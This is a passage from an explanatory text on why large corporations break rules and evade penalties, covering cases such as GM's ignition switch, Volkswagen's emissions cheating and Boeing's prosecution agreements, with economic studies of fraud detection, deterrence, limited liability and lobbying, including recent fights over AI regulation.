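Critics find the account of scattered knowledge too kind to GM. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, wrote to Valukas that his report amounted to a corporate defence against criminal charges. It argued that GM's senior managers had long regarded stalling as a safety defect, regardless of its effect on the airbags. The Center's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* added that GM itself had sent NHTSA 2,004 claims of death and injury involving the recalled cars. Valukas was also one of the lawyers who represented GM in its settlement with prosecutors.

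The admitted facts partly support the critics. In 2005, a senior manager kept the word "stall" out of the bulletin to dealers to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. A dealer who searched for "stall" after a customer complained would not have found the bulletin, and only about 430 customers received the free key insert it offered. So there was some concealment from early on. But hiding a stall from a regulator is different from knowing that the airbags won't work, and there is strong evidence that most of the people involved did not connect the two problems until 2011 or 2012.

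GM acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the ignition switch may have stopped the airbags from working. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reports at least 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries. GM paid $900 million under a **deferred prosecution agreement**, a settlement in which prosecutors suspend criminal charges against a company that pays and promises reform. GM also had to accept an independent monitor to review how it shared engineering data and decided on recalls, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan US Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*.

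### Volkswagen and the predictable test

From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software deliberately designed to cheat official emissions tests. The software switched on the full pollution controls when it recognised a test and turned them down on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later explained that it checked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A laboratory test differs from normal driving because the car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds, and nobody turns the wheel.

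Regulators' tests accurately measured how the cars performed, but only under test conditions. The cars had to perform well only during the short test, just as warehouse packers who know when their supervisor is coming have to work well only during the visit.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by accident. A non-profit group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, had commissioned them to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads, and it expected the results to show Europeans how clean diesel could be. The researchers put portable equipment in the cars and drove them around California and beyond. Two Volkswagens had met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs, in a laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times.

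The researchers published their results in May 2014, but they had measured only the exhaust and had not examined the software, so they did not know what caused the difference. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and that December it recalled cars in the United States to update their software. California's regulator retested the cars and found that little had changed. Volkswagen admitted what it had done in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve the next year's diesel models without an explanation.

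Better record-keeping would have helped GM's engineers, and perhaps NHTSA. At Volkswagen, it would only have helped the people running the scheme coordinate it. A measurement that the company did not control and could not predict exposed them. The regulators then got an explanation because they could withhold something Volkswagen needed, whereas NHTSA never seriously pressed GM about the switch.

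### What does it mean for a company to "know" something?

Many crimes require the offender to know what they are doing, which is hard to prove even about one person. It is harder to prove about a company, because a company has no mind of its own and courts have to decide whose knowledge counts.

Under the usual rule in US federal courts, a company is legally responsible for what an employee does in the course of her job if she means at least partly to benefit the company. This rule works well when one employee knew all the relevant facts and acted on them, but badly when that knowledge was split among several employees.

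The **collective knowledge doctrine** allows a court to treat a company as knowing everything its employees know between them. It is best known from *United States v. Bank of New England*, a 1987 appeal. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer handed a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000 but together for more, and took the total in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeal court approved, reasoning that a company that divides up its work should not escape liability because its knowledge is divided as well.

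Applied literally, the doctrine would mean that GM knew by about 2004 that its cars were deadly, since some employees knew about the switch and others about the airbags. Many courts have been reluctant to go so far, particularly when a crime requires an intention to deceive, because combining what innocent employees knew separately doesn't show that any of them had one. In 2010, a federal appeal court in Washington refused to let the government use the doctrine to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims. Even in the bank's case, there was evidence that employees had been wilfully blind to the rule.

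Prosecutors charged GM only for what it did from the spring of 2012, when particular employees demonstrably knew about the danger, and not for the earlier years, when the knowledge was spread across departments. According to a footnote in the settlement, US law had no criminal penalty for failing to report a safety defect, however serious, so prosecutors had to show that GM had committed some other crime. They charged it with concealing facts from a regulator and with defrauding its customers, both of which require intent. According to another footnote, the duty to report applied to the company and not to any individual employee.

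The General Motors (GM) that sold the first faulty cars went bankrupt in 2009, and a new company with almost the same name bought most of its business. The new GM admitted what the old one had done and known, but did not admit that it shared the old company's knowledge or responsibility.

Holding a company guilty only when one person knew all the facts gives managers less reason to bring those facts together, and they may even tell staff to put less in writing. But if courts add up what everyone knew, a company can be convicted of a crime that nobody in it intended. Legislators can avoid the question by making the company liable for the harm itself, or for failing to take reasonable precautions, so that a prosecutor doesn't have to prove when a company such as GM "knew".

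### How much corporate fraud goes unseen?

Nobody can count undetected offences directly, but if an event exposed nearly all the fraud in one group of companies, researchers could compare that group with the rest. The collapse of Arthur Andersen was nearly such an event.

Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and audited about a fifth of large US public companies. It also audited Enron, an energy company whose accounts turned out in late 2001 to be deeply misleading. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to examine their new clients closely. Journalists and investors were also looking for similar cases.

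In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2014), Dyck, Morse and Zingales used this episode to estimate the share of fraud that comes to light in normal times. If Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, and the extra scrutiny revealed all their frauds, the share is

*d = f₀ / f₁*,

where *f₀* is the rate at which fraud emerged at other companies and *f₁* the rate at Andersen's former clients. For example, if fraud emerged at 1% of other companies and 3% of former clients, people normally detect one fraud in three.

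The 2014 draft put the share at a quarter. The three economists later revised it to about a third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting only misconduct that had begun before Andersen's downfall and came to light by the end of 2003. The result depends on the kind of misconduct:

| Kind of misconduct | Estimated share detected |
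|---|---|
| Fraud that auditors exposed | 29% |
| Accounts that companies had to correct, other than clerical errors | 34% |
| Alleged fraud in shareholders' lawsuits | 47% |
| Accounting cases brought by the US financial regulator, the SEC | 52% |

The headline figure combines the first two rows because new auditors were most likely to uncover those kinds of problems. They were unlikely to find a price-fixing agreement, for example, which could also lead to a shareholders' lawsuit.

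Shareholder lawsuits alleged fraud at about 3.4% of large companies in an average year. If those lawsuits caught a third of all cases, about 10% of large companies were committing securities fraud at any given time, mostly by misleading investors.

The estimate assumes that fraud was as common among Andersen's clients as elsewhere, and that the scrutiny exposed all of it. By eight measures, the clients had looked no more dishonest than other companies before 2001, and from 2004 to 2006, after the scrutiny had faded, the two groups again had similar rates of detected misconduct. If the scrutiny missed some frauds, the true detection rate is below a third. The rate could also be higher than estimated, because nervous new auditors may have insisted on correcting accounts that another competent auditor would have passed. The numbers are also small, with only 21 cases in the first row. "Fraud"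 here mostly means allegations that companies settled out of court.

None of this gives a detection rate for unsafe cars or illegal emissions. Financial misconduct may well be easier to detect than waste dumped in a river at night, because its victims have lawyers and share prices are on public record.

### Changing who pays the auditor

Companies normally pay their own auditors, as Andersen's clients did, so an auditor risks losing a customer by reporting bad news. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when the auditor no longer depends on the company.

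In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors were supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution in the air and water. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The average audit was priced at about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), well below the estimated cost of the measurements, so some auditors probably did not take them.

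The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment with all 473 eligible plants around two large cities. They randomly selected about half for a new system, which lasted two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to pay for the measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
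- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate. The better half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the worst quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the second year, engineers made surprise visits to some of these plants too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual pollution.

Under the old system, auditors' reports were often false. For soot and other particles in the air, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

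The new system reduced this false compliance by about 80%. The improvement did not come from choosing better auditors, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants that were not their customers.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for large violations. Accurate reports would probably reduce pollution less where the regulator never acts on them.

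The experiment cannot show which part of the new system mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without surprise checks, for instance, a plant could bribe the auditor assigned to it. Some cheating also continued under the new system, where 39% of particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% when engineers checked.

These were small and medium-sized plants, and measuring what comes out of a chimney is easier than finding out what is happening inside a large corporation. An independent auditor could have measured in minutes how much force it took to turn GM's ignition switch, as GM's staff eventually did with scales for weighing fish from a tackle shop, but only if somebody had first thought to measure it.

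### Rewarding employees who report

Employees see things that no auditor would think to look for. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part in exposing fraud, and that detection did not depend mainly on investors, auditors and the SEC.

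An employee who reports her company risks her job and may never find another in the same industry, so US law offers whistleblowers money. People who expose fraud against the government can receive up to 30% of what it recovers. Since 2010, the SEC has also paid people whose information led to penalties above $1 million between 10% and 30% of those penalties.

Dyck and colleagues found that such rewards make a significant difference. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where rewards are often available because the government pays many of the bills, but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in many other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. British financial regulators reviewed the American schemes in 2014 and advised against copying them, saying there was no evidence that payments brought in more or better reports. They also worried that employees might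 bypass their company's own reporting channels, or let a small fraud grow until it was worth reporting.

A reward can only persuade employees to report what they know. A large enough sum might well have persuaded one of the Volkswagen engineers who understood the software to report it. But no reward would have persuaded a GM engineer in 2005 to report that the switch disabled the airbags, because the engineers working on it hadn't realised that it did.

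### Inspectors with a desk in the building

A regulator can also put its own people inside the company. At the largest US banks, teams of government examiners work year-round, reading internal reports and questioning managers. They don't have to wait for the bank to decide that something is worth reporting, and they can learn how a complicated business works.

More supervision seems to make banks safer. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the largest banks in each district of the US central bank with similar banks in districts that have bigger ones. The largest banks in a district get more of the supervisors' time. Their loans were less risky and their results steadier, and they were no less profitable. Kandrac and Schlusche studied a regulator's office that lost many of its supervisors when it moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983.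 Savings banks in its district then took more risks than those elsewhere. Both studies are about the amount of supervision, so they don't show whether it helps to have examiners permanently in the building.

Permanent examiners may come to see the business as its managers do, even without industry pressure on their agency. They can also have the right information and fail to follow it up. Staff at the bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened millions of accounts that customers may never have asked for. The regulator with examiners at the bank later reviewed its own work and found that in January 2010 its senior examiner there had known of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales incentives. He raised them with the executive in charge, but the review found no record that examiners investigated the cause. The practice became widely known almost four years later, when the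 *Los Angeles Times* reported on it.

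## Why do penalties often fail to change what a large corporation does?

Even when an inspector proves that a company broke the law, punishing the company will prevent the next offence only if the people who would commit it expect to lose more than they gain. A large corporation can often arrange its affairs so that they don't, and courts and prosecutors are often reluctant to impose a severe penalty.

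### When breaking the law pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic condition in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A penalty deters someone who weighs costs against benefits only if

*p × F > G*,

where *p* is the chance of punishment, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain from the offence.

Suppose a company can make €100 million by breaking the law and has a one-in-three chance of getting caught, which is about the share of corporate fraud that Dyck, Morse and Zingales think comes to light. If the fine equals the €100 million gain, the company still comes out €67 million ahead on average. The fine has to exceed €300 million before the company should expect to lose money. If prosecutors also lose or drop half of the cases they discover, it has to exceed €600 million.

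The chemical manufacturer DuPont seems to have faced this calculation. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2017), Shapira and Zingales used internal documents to study why the company kept releasing a toxic chemical that eventually cost it around a billion dollars. They concluded that polluting had looked like the profitable choice at any reasonable estimate of the chance of getting caught, and that DuPont had not been ignorant or badly run.

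### The deterrence trap

A company cannot pay more than it has, so no fine can deter it from a crime when the gain is greater than the company's wealth multiplied by the chance of getting caught. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) calls this the **deterrence trap**. In its example, a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime. If the chance of getting caught is 8%, the fine would have to be at least $12.5 million, which the company doesn't have. Nor can a judge send the company to prison instead, as they could with a penniless person.

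The trap can also matter for the largest corporations, even though they can pay almost any fine. A large corporation usually consists of many legally separate companies, and limited liability protects a parent company from its subsidiaries' debts much as it protects other shareholders.

**Example: the subsidiary with €150 million**

Suppose one of a corporation's subsidiaries commits the €100 million offence and pays the proceeds to its parent as a dividend. The subsidiary then has €150 million left. If a court fines it €400 million, it can pay only that €150 million before going bankrupt. If the chance of getting caught is one in three, the expected penalty is €50 million, so the corporation gains €50 million on average. Raising the fine to €4 billion would make no difference. The offence would become unprofitable only if the chance of getting caught rose above two in three.

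The corporation can't entirely count on this, because courts sometimes make a parent company pay, and they can order the return of a dividend that left a subsidiary unable to pay its debts.

### What happened when parents became harder to sue

Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, tested whether companies take advantage of this protection. A 1980 US law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million for each site on the government's priority list. When a subsidiary went bankrupt, courts in some parts of the country made its parent pay if the parent had controlled the subsidiary or had been able to. Courts elsewhere did so only if the parent had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. After that, a parent that had not abused the corporate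 form owed nothing unless it had operated the polluting site itself.

The ruling gave parents better protection for about half the plants in the data and changed little for the rest. Akey and Appel compared the two groups from 1994 to 2003, using emissions the plants reported to the Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They compared plants with the same parent, and plants using the same chemicals, so that trouble at one corporation or a ban on one chemical would not distort the result.

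In the five years after the ruling, the newly protected plants released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They cut back by 15–17% on process changes that reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment, but did not produce more or employ more people. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances, which are the most likely to leave a bill unpaid.

The increase is modest, perhaps because separate rules still governed waste at working plants. The plants reported their own emissions, and most reported releasing nothing into the ground. The study also concerns clean-up bills, not criminal fines. Still, it is hard to attribute the result to dirty businesses choosing to have more subsidiaries, because the courts' earlier rules were not designed as an experiment on these companies. That choice could still explain the result of a later study of chemical companies,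 described by the Strategic Management Society, in which each extra layer of companies in a group went with 39% higher toxic emissions.

### Who pays a company's fine

When a company pays a fine, the money comes from people. Coffee distinguishes four groups:

- Shareholders own something that is now worth less.
- Lenders hold the debts of a riskier company.
- Employees may lose their jobs if the fine is large enough to endanger the company.
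- Customers may pay higher prices if the company has few competitors.

Shareholders may have profited from the offence, so making them pay is not obviously unfair. A penalty for price-fixing is harder to defend if the company recovers the money from the customers it overcharged. Coffee argues that a fine can also lead to layoffs, because most companies keep some unprofitable operations going for years and close them when a crisis makes them look for savings. This answers an objection an economist might raise, that a fine, once paid, gives a company no reason to dismiss anyone whose work is profitable.

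Judges can foresee these effects, and Coffee thinks this is why they have been lenient. After a price-fixing conspiracy among makers of electrical equipment in the 1950s, General Electric received the largest fine, $437,500, or about 0.1% of its profit. Coffee imagines that if a judge announced a fine of $25 million instead, the company would warn that it might have to close plants, and the judge would soon hear from unions, newspapers and members of Congress.

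Very high penalties also push companies to settle even when they have done nothing wrong. If someone sues a company for $30 million and has a 10% chance of winning, the company saves money on average by settling for $2.5 million.

Fines have grown a lot since then, but so have the companies. In September 2025, the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own services in online advertising. That was about 1% of the 2024 revenue of its parent, Alphabet. In the same month, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims by the US Federal Trade Commission that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without proper consent. The penalty was $1 billion, or 0.16% of Amazon's 2024 revenue, and the rest was for refunds. In April 2025, the Commission had fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the EU's new law on digital markets. Each fine was less than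 0.2% of the company's revenue for the previous year.

The companies could easily afford fines at these percentages, but we can't tell from the percentages alone whether the fines were too low to deter, because that depends on what each company gained, often over many years, and how likely it was to get caught. An order to stop may also cost a company more than the fine. The Commission fined Google and ordered it to end the practices, and if they were very profitable, ending them would cost Google more than the fine did.

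Coffee's solution is an "equity fine", which a company pays in newly issued shares instead of cash. The company keeps the money it needs for wages and investment, while its existing shareholders own a smaller part of it. The fine can also be larger, because a company's shares are often worth far more than the cash it can raise. Coffee (2021) still recommended equity fines forty years later, and complained that cash fines now seemed mainly to make share prices rise. But a share price can rise on the day of a settlement even if the fine hurts shareholders, because investors may have marked the shares down months earlier, when the scandal broke, and then found that the fine was smaller than they feared.

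### Why prosecutors settle

US prosecutors can punish a company without convicting it. They can suspend the charges under a deferred prosecution agreement, as they did with GM, or sign a **non-prosecution agreement**, promising not to prosecute as long as the company meets its terms. The Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors describes both as a "middle ground" between dropping a case and obtaining a conviction.

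One reason prosecutors settle is that a conviction can harm bystanders. The Justice Department's guidelines, as quoted by Prison Legal News, ask prosecutors to consider "disproportionate harm to shareholders, pension holders, employees" and others who are not personally to blame. Arthur Andersen's collapse illustrates the concern. After prosecutors charged the firm in 2002 over the destruction of documents about Enron, its clients left and tens of thousands of people had to find other jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, when almost nothing was left of the firm.

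A trial is also slow, expensive and uncertain. In the getAbstract Journal interview *The Prosecutor’s Role Has Been Minimized*, Coffee said the biggest obstacle to prosecuting people at large banks was a "logistical mismatch" between the banks and the prosecutors' offices.

Finally, the government may need the company. Boeing builds military aircraft as well as airliners, and Fortune (2025) reported that a conviction could have put its status as a federal contractor at risk. If Boeing had lost that status, the government would have had to make an exception for it or find another supplier for aircraft that perhaps no other company could build.

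All three reasons are stronger for a larger company. They also lower *p* in Becker's formula, because a company that expects prosecutors to settle has less to fear from getting caught.

### Boeing's three agreements

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after take-off in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A ruling by the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeal court, *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), attributes the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with changes Boeing had made to the aircraft's flight control software. Prosecutors alleged that two Boeing employees had deliberately misled the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), about those changes.

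In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and signed a deferred prosecution agreement with it the same day. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the $2.5 billion reported in headlines. According to DW's *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle US criminal probe* (2021), $1.77 billion of the total was compensation for airlines and $500 million was for the victims' families. PubKGroup explains that prosecutors did not require an independent monitor because they blamed the concealment on particular individuals instead of the whole company.

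The agreement did not produce the reforms it required. In May 2024, the Department of Justice found that Boeing had breached it by failing to set up and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations, according to the department's public record of the case, *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Prosecutors could then have taken Boeing to trial with a signed confession. Instead, in July they agreed that Boeing would plead guilty and accept probation and a monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected this deal in December 2024, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor.

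The third agreement was more lenient. In May 2025, prosecutors offered to drop the charge altogether. The Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Consent Motion* (2025) gives the terms:

- Boeing would admit to conspiring to obstruct the FAA's work.
- The penalty would rise to $487.2 million, which prosecutors described as the legal maximum. Boeing had already paid half of it in 2021.
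- Boeing would pay another $444.5 million to the victims' families.
- It would spend $455 million on its own compliance, safety and quality programmes.
- It would hire a compliance consultant, who would report to the government.

The new money came to about $1.14 billion, and Boeing would spend the largest share on itself.

Prosecutors argued that the deal guaranteed immediate benefits and avoided the risk of losing at trial. They also said Boeing had improved and the FAA now had many full-time inspectors in Boeing's main factories. The families disagreed about the deal. Some wanted a trial, while relatives of more than 110 victims supported the agreement, wanted some kind of settlement, or did not oppose one. Some of these relatives were tired of reliving the crashes in court.

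O'Connor sided with the critics on most points. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he called the government's supposed risk of losing "unserious", because Boeing's chief executive and top lawyer had signed a confession covering every element of the charge. He noted that the government had once insisted on an independent monitor because Boeing could not reform itself, and now trusted Boeing to pick its own consultant. But he dismissed the case that November, since the law did not let him refuse merely because he thought the prosecutors had misjudged the public interest.

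The families appealed. In March 2026, the Fifth Circuit ruled that prosecutors had respected the families' right to be consulted, and that the court itself had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. In May it refused to rehear the case, and the ruling took effect in June. Prosecutors can still revive the charge if Boeing breaks the two-year agreement.

The Boeing case shows a weakness in the threat behind deferred prosecution agreements. These agreements rely on the company's fear of a conviction, but when Boeing broke its first agreement, the government still had most of the reasons it had in 2021 for avoiding one. Boeing might have behaved worse without that agreement, and one company's history can't settle how well they work in general.

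### Evidence that enforcement works

Companies do respond to penalties in some circumstances. Akey and Appel found that plants became dirtier after the ruling, which is evidence that the fear of liability had been keeping them cleaner.

Fines can also influence companies that don't receive them. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Shimshack and Ward studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. An additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills improved almost as much as the mill that paid, presumably because they had learned that their regulator was willing to impose fines, which raised their estimate of *p* in Becker's formula.

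Paper mills, however, are a favourable case for fines. They must regularly measure and report what they discharge, so a regulator can detect most violations without an inspection. A fine can't have the same effect on an offence that companies expect to keep hidden. The study also concerns routine breaches of pollution limits, which a mill can often fix by running its equipment more carefully, rather than practices on which its whole business depends.

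An article on the blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement proposes abolishing corporate fines and ordering companies to reform instead. But Coffee sees little evidence that companies' compliance programmes work, and in Boeing's case it was the reform that failed. It is much harder for a court to check that a company has reformed than that it has paid a fine.

### Punishing the people who decide

A manager faces different risks from the company he works for. In Coffee's example, a crime carries a 40% risk of getting the company convicted, while obeying the law carries a 50% risk that the manager will miss his profit target and lose his job. He may choose the crime even though it is a terrible risk for the company. Head office sets the target and leaves him to work out how to meet it. If head office prefers not to hear the details, it won't find out how he did it.

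Coffee describes a chemical company that dumped mercury into the Niagara River. A consultant to the prosecution told Coffee that the plant's manager seemed to have feared head office would close the obsolete plant if it had to pay for new equipment. A larger fine on the company would have given head office another reason to close the plant, so it might have made the manager more anxious to hide the mercury.

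A prison sentence avoids several of these problems. An executive cannot pass it on to customers or leave it with a bankrupt subsidiary, and it threatens her whether she is rich or poor. A criminal record also harms her more than it harms a company, because she may never work in the industry again.

Good measurements of how executives respond to personal liability are scarce. One of the clearest comes from nineteenth-century New England, where bank managers could lose their own property if their bank failed. New laws then protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran found that banks run by men who married under the new laws, and so had less to lose, took on more debt, were more likely to break lending rules, and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. But these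 managers ran small local banks and risked losing property, not going to prison, so the study only indirectly supports prosecuting the executives of a modern corporation.

Proving that a particular executive is guilty is harder, because many people take part in a large company's decisions. Coffee argues that lower and middle managers commit most of the worst safety and environmental offences, under pressure from their superiors. Legislators could hold executives responsible for whatever their staff do, but Coffee notes in *Crime and the Corporation* that this would go against American legal tradition. It might also discourage careful people from taking jobs in which a subordinate's offence could send them to prison.

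In the Boeing case, prosecutors did charge an individual, a technical pilot who had worked on testing the 737 MAX. His main defence was that he was a scapegoat for the failings of Boeing's corporate culture, and a jury acquitted him. Prosecutors later cited his acquittal as a reason not to risk a trial against Boeing. O'Connor was unconvinced, because the pilot had blamed Boeing, and prosecutors would be blaming Boeing too.

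Coffee recommends prosecuting the company and the individuals together. Much of the evidence is the same, and each defendant can hope for a lighter sentence by testifying against the others. A middle manager who expects his employer to blame everything on him has good reason to keep the email in which his boss told him to meet the target and not tell her the details.

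## How do large corporations shape, delay and avoid the rules?

A company can avoid punishment without hiding anything by persuading the government to drop or weaken a rule before it takes effect. Large corporations have more money for this than most of the people the rules protect. They usually also have more at stake in each rule, and they know more about the business it covers.

### Two dollars each

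Suppose a new safety rule would cost one company $100 million a year and save 100 million people $2 each. The public would gain $200 million a year, twice what the company would lose. The company still has good reason to fight the rule. A lobbying campaign pays for itself within a year if

*d × V > L*,

where *d* is the reduction in the chance that the rule passes, *V* what the rule would cost the company in a year, and *L* the cost of the campaign. A campaign that lowers the chance by ten percentage points is worth up to $10 million to the company.

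For each member of the public, *V* is $2. Even if one letter to a legislator were certain to settle the matter, $2 would barely make up for the stamp and the half hour spent writing. Each person would also get the $2 if somebody else wrote the letter. The public could match a $5 million campaign if 100 million people gave five cents each, but collecting the money would cost far more than it brought in.

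The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Engstrom (2013), a legal scholar, calls this imbalance "asymmetric stakes". George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation that benefits them, such as licences that keep out competitors.

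Companies can have the same problem as the public. If the rule cost fifty companies $2 million each, every company would prefer the others to pay for the campaign against it. Trade associations get around this by charging all their members a fee.

Olson's reasoning explains who is likely to take part in a fight over rules, but not who will win. Technology companies lost one in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

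### What lobbyists sell

Many lobbyists once worked for the politicians they now lobby. People call this movement between government and lobbying the **revolving door**. Clients might hire these lobbyists for their knowledge of how laws are made or for their powerful friends.

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, separated the value of lobbyists' contacts from the value of their knowledge. When a US senator leaves office, a lobbyist who used to work for that senator loses a contact in the Senate but still knows just as much about its procedures. Such lobbyists' revenue immediately fell by 24% and did not soon recover. The fall was larger if the senator had been more senior.

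A lobbyist who brought in $400,000 a year would therefore lose about $96,000. Her remaining revenue might come from her expertise or other contacts. The result is good evidence that clients pay for access to particular politicians, but it doesn't show how often that access gets them the law they want.

The chip manufacturer Nvidia got at least part of what it lobbied for. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the US government for months to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chips to China. In December 2025 the government agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy them. By May 2026 it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips made by Nvidia and its rival AMD, but none had shipped, and Nvidia later said it had halted its H200 shipments to China. By November, members of both parties in Congress were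 pushing for tighter controls.

Lobbying can also fail completely. In May 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked the governor of Connecticut to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

### Facts from an interested party

Regulators depend on companies for much of their information, so they can't simply refuse to listen, even when a company has something to gain from what it tells them.

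CCIA's chief economist, for example, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. He attributed about $561 billion of this to extra tax revenue from companies adopting AI faster. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. A legislator can discount the figure because she knows it came from CCIA.

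She can't do this if a company's argument reaches her through somebody who seems independent. In the United States, an agency usually publishes a draft rule and invites comments before making it final. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2018), in *Hall of Mirrors*, studied comments by companies and by non-profit groups that had received grants from the companies' charitable foundations. Their data cover federal rules from 2003 to 2016. They found that:

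- a recent grant made a non-profit 76% more likely to comment on a rule that the donor company had also commented on, according to a summary by the business school Chicago Booth
- non-profits and their donors used more similar language, and this was not because they used the same words to argue opposite sides
- an agency's discussion of its final rule was closer to the company's comments when groups it had recently funded also commented.

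The 76% is a relative increase. If one non-profit in 100 would comment without a grant, fewer than two in 100 would comment with one.

**Example: one opinion or two**

Suppose an official thinks a company's claim is as likely to be true as false, and that anyone who comments on such claims is right 80% of the time. If the company and a charity each support the claim independently, the official should be 94% confident that it is true. If the company funds the charity and the charity is only repeating the company's opinion, she should be 80% confident. She can't tell which figure is right unless she knows about the funding.

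Companies may choose to fund groups that already agree with them. Bertrand and colleagues adjusted for shared interests but could not assign grants at random. The similarity between comments and final rules is also hard to interpret, because an agency may discuss a company's argument at length in order to reject it.

In the 2010s, several American campaigns for taxes and other rules on sugary drinks failed when non-profits spoke against them. Reporters later found that these groups had received money from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

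### Suing and waiting

If the $100 million rule passes, the company can challenge it in court. Suppose the case costs $5 million and delays the rule by a year. The company saves $95 million even if it is certain to lose, while the public goes without $200 million in benefits. The company saves nothing if the judge lets the rule take effect while the case continues. Some challenges deserve to succeed, because agencies and legislatures sometimes exceed their powers.

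A lawsuit can put pressure on a government before any judge rules on it. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Department of Justice sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with one based mainly on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the change, since legislators may have had other reasons to want a simpler law.

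In June 2026, a group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed a proposed three-year federal freeze on state AI laws. They warned that the industry would use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

A company's lawyers can also contact investigators long before a case reaches court. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer. US Commerce Department agents spent months investigating whether Megaspeed had smuggled chips, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Department of Justice in late 2025. The Commerce Department said it had followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies in November 2026.

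### Moving the activity or changing its label

A rule covers only certain places and activities, so a company can sometimes avoid it by moving elsewhere or by arranging its business so that a different rule applies.

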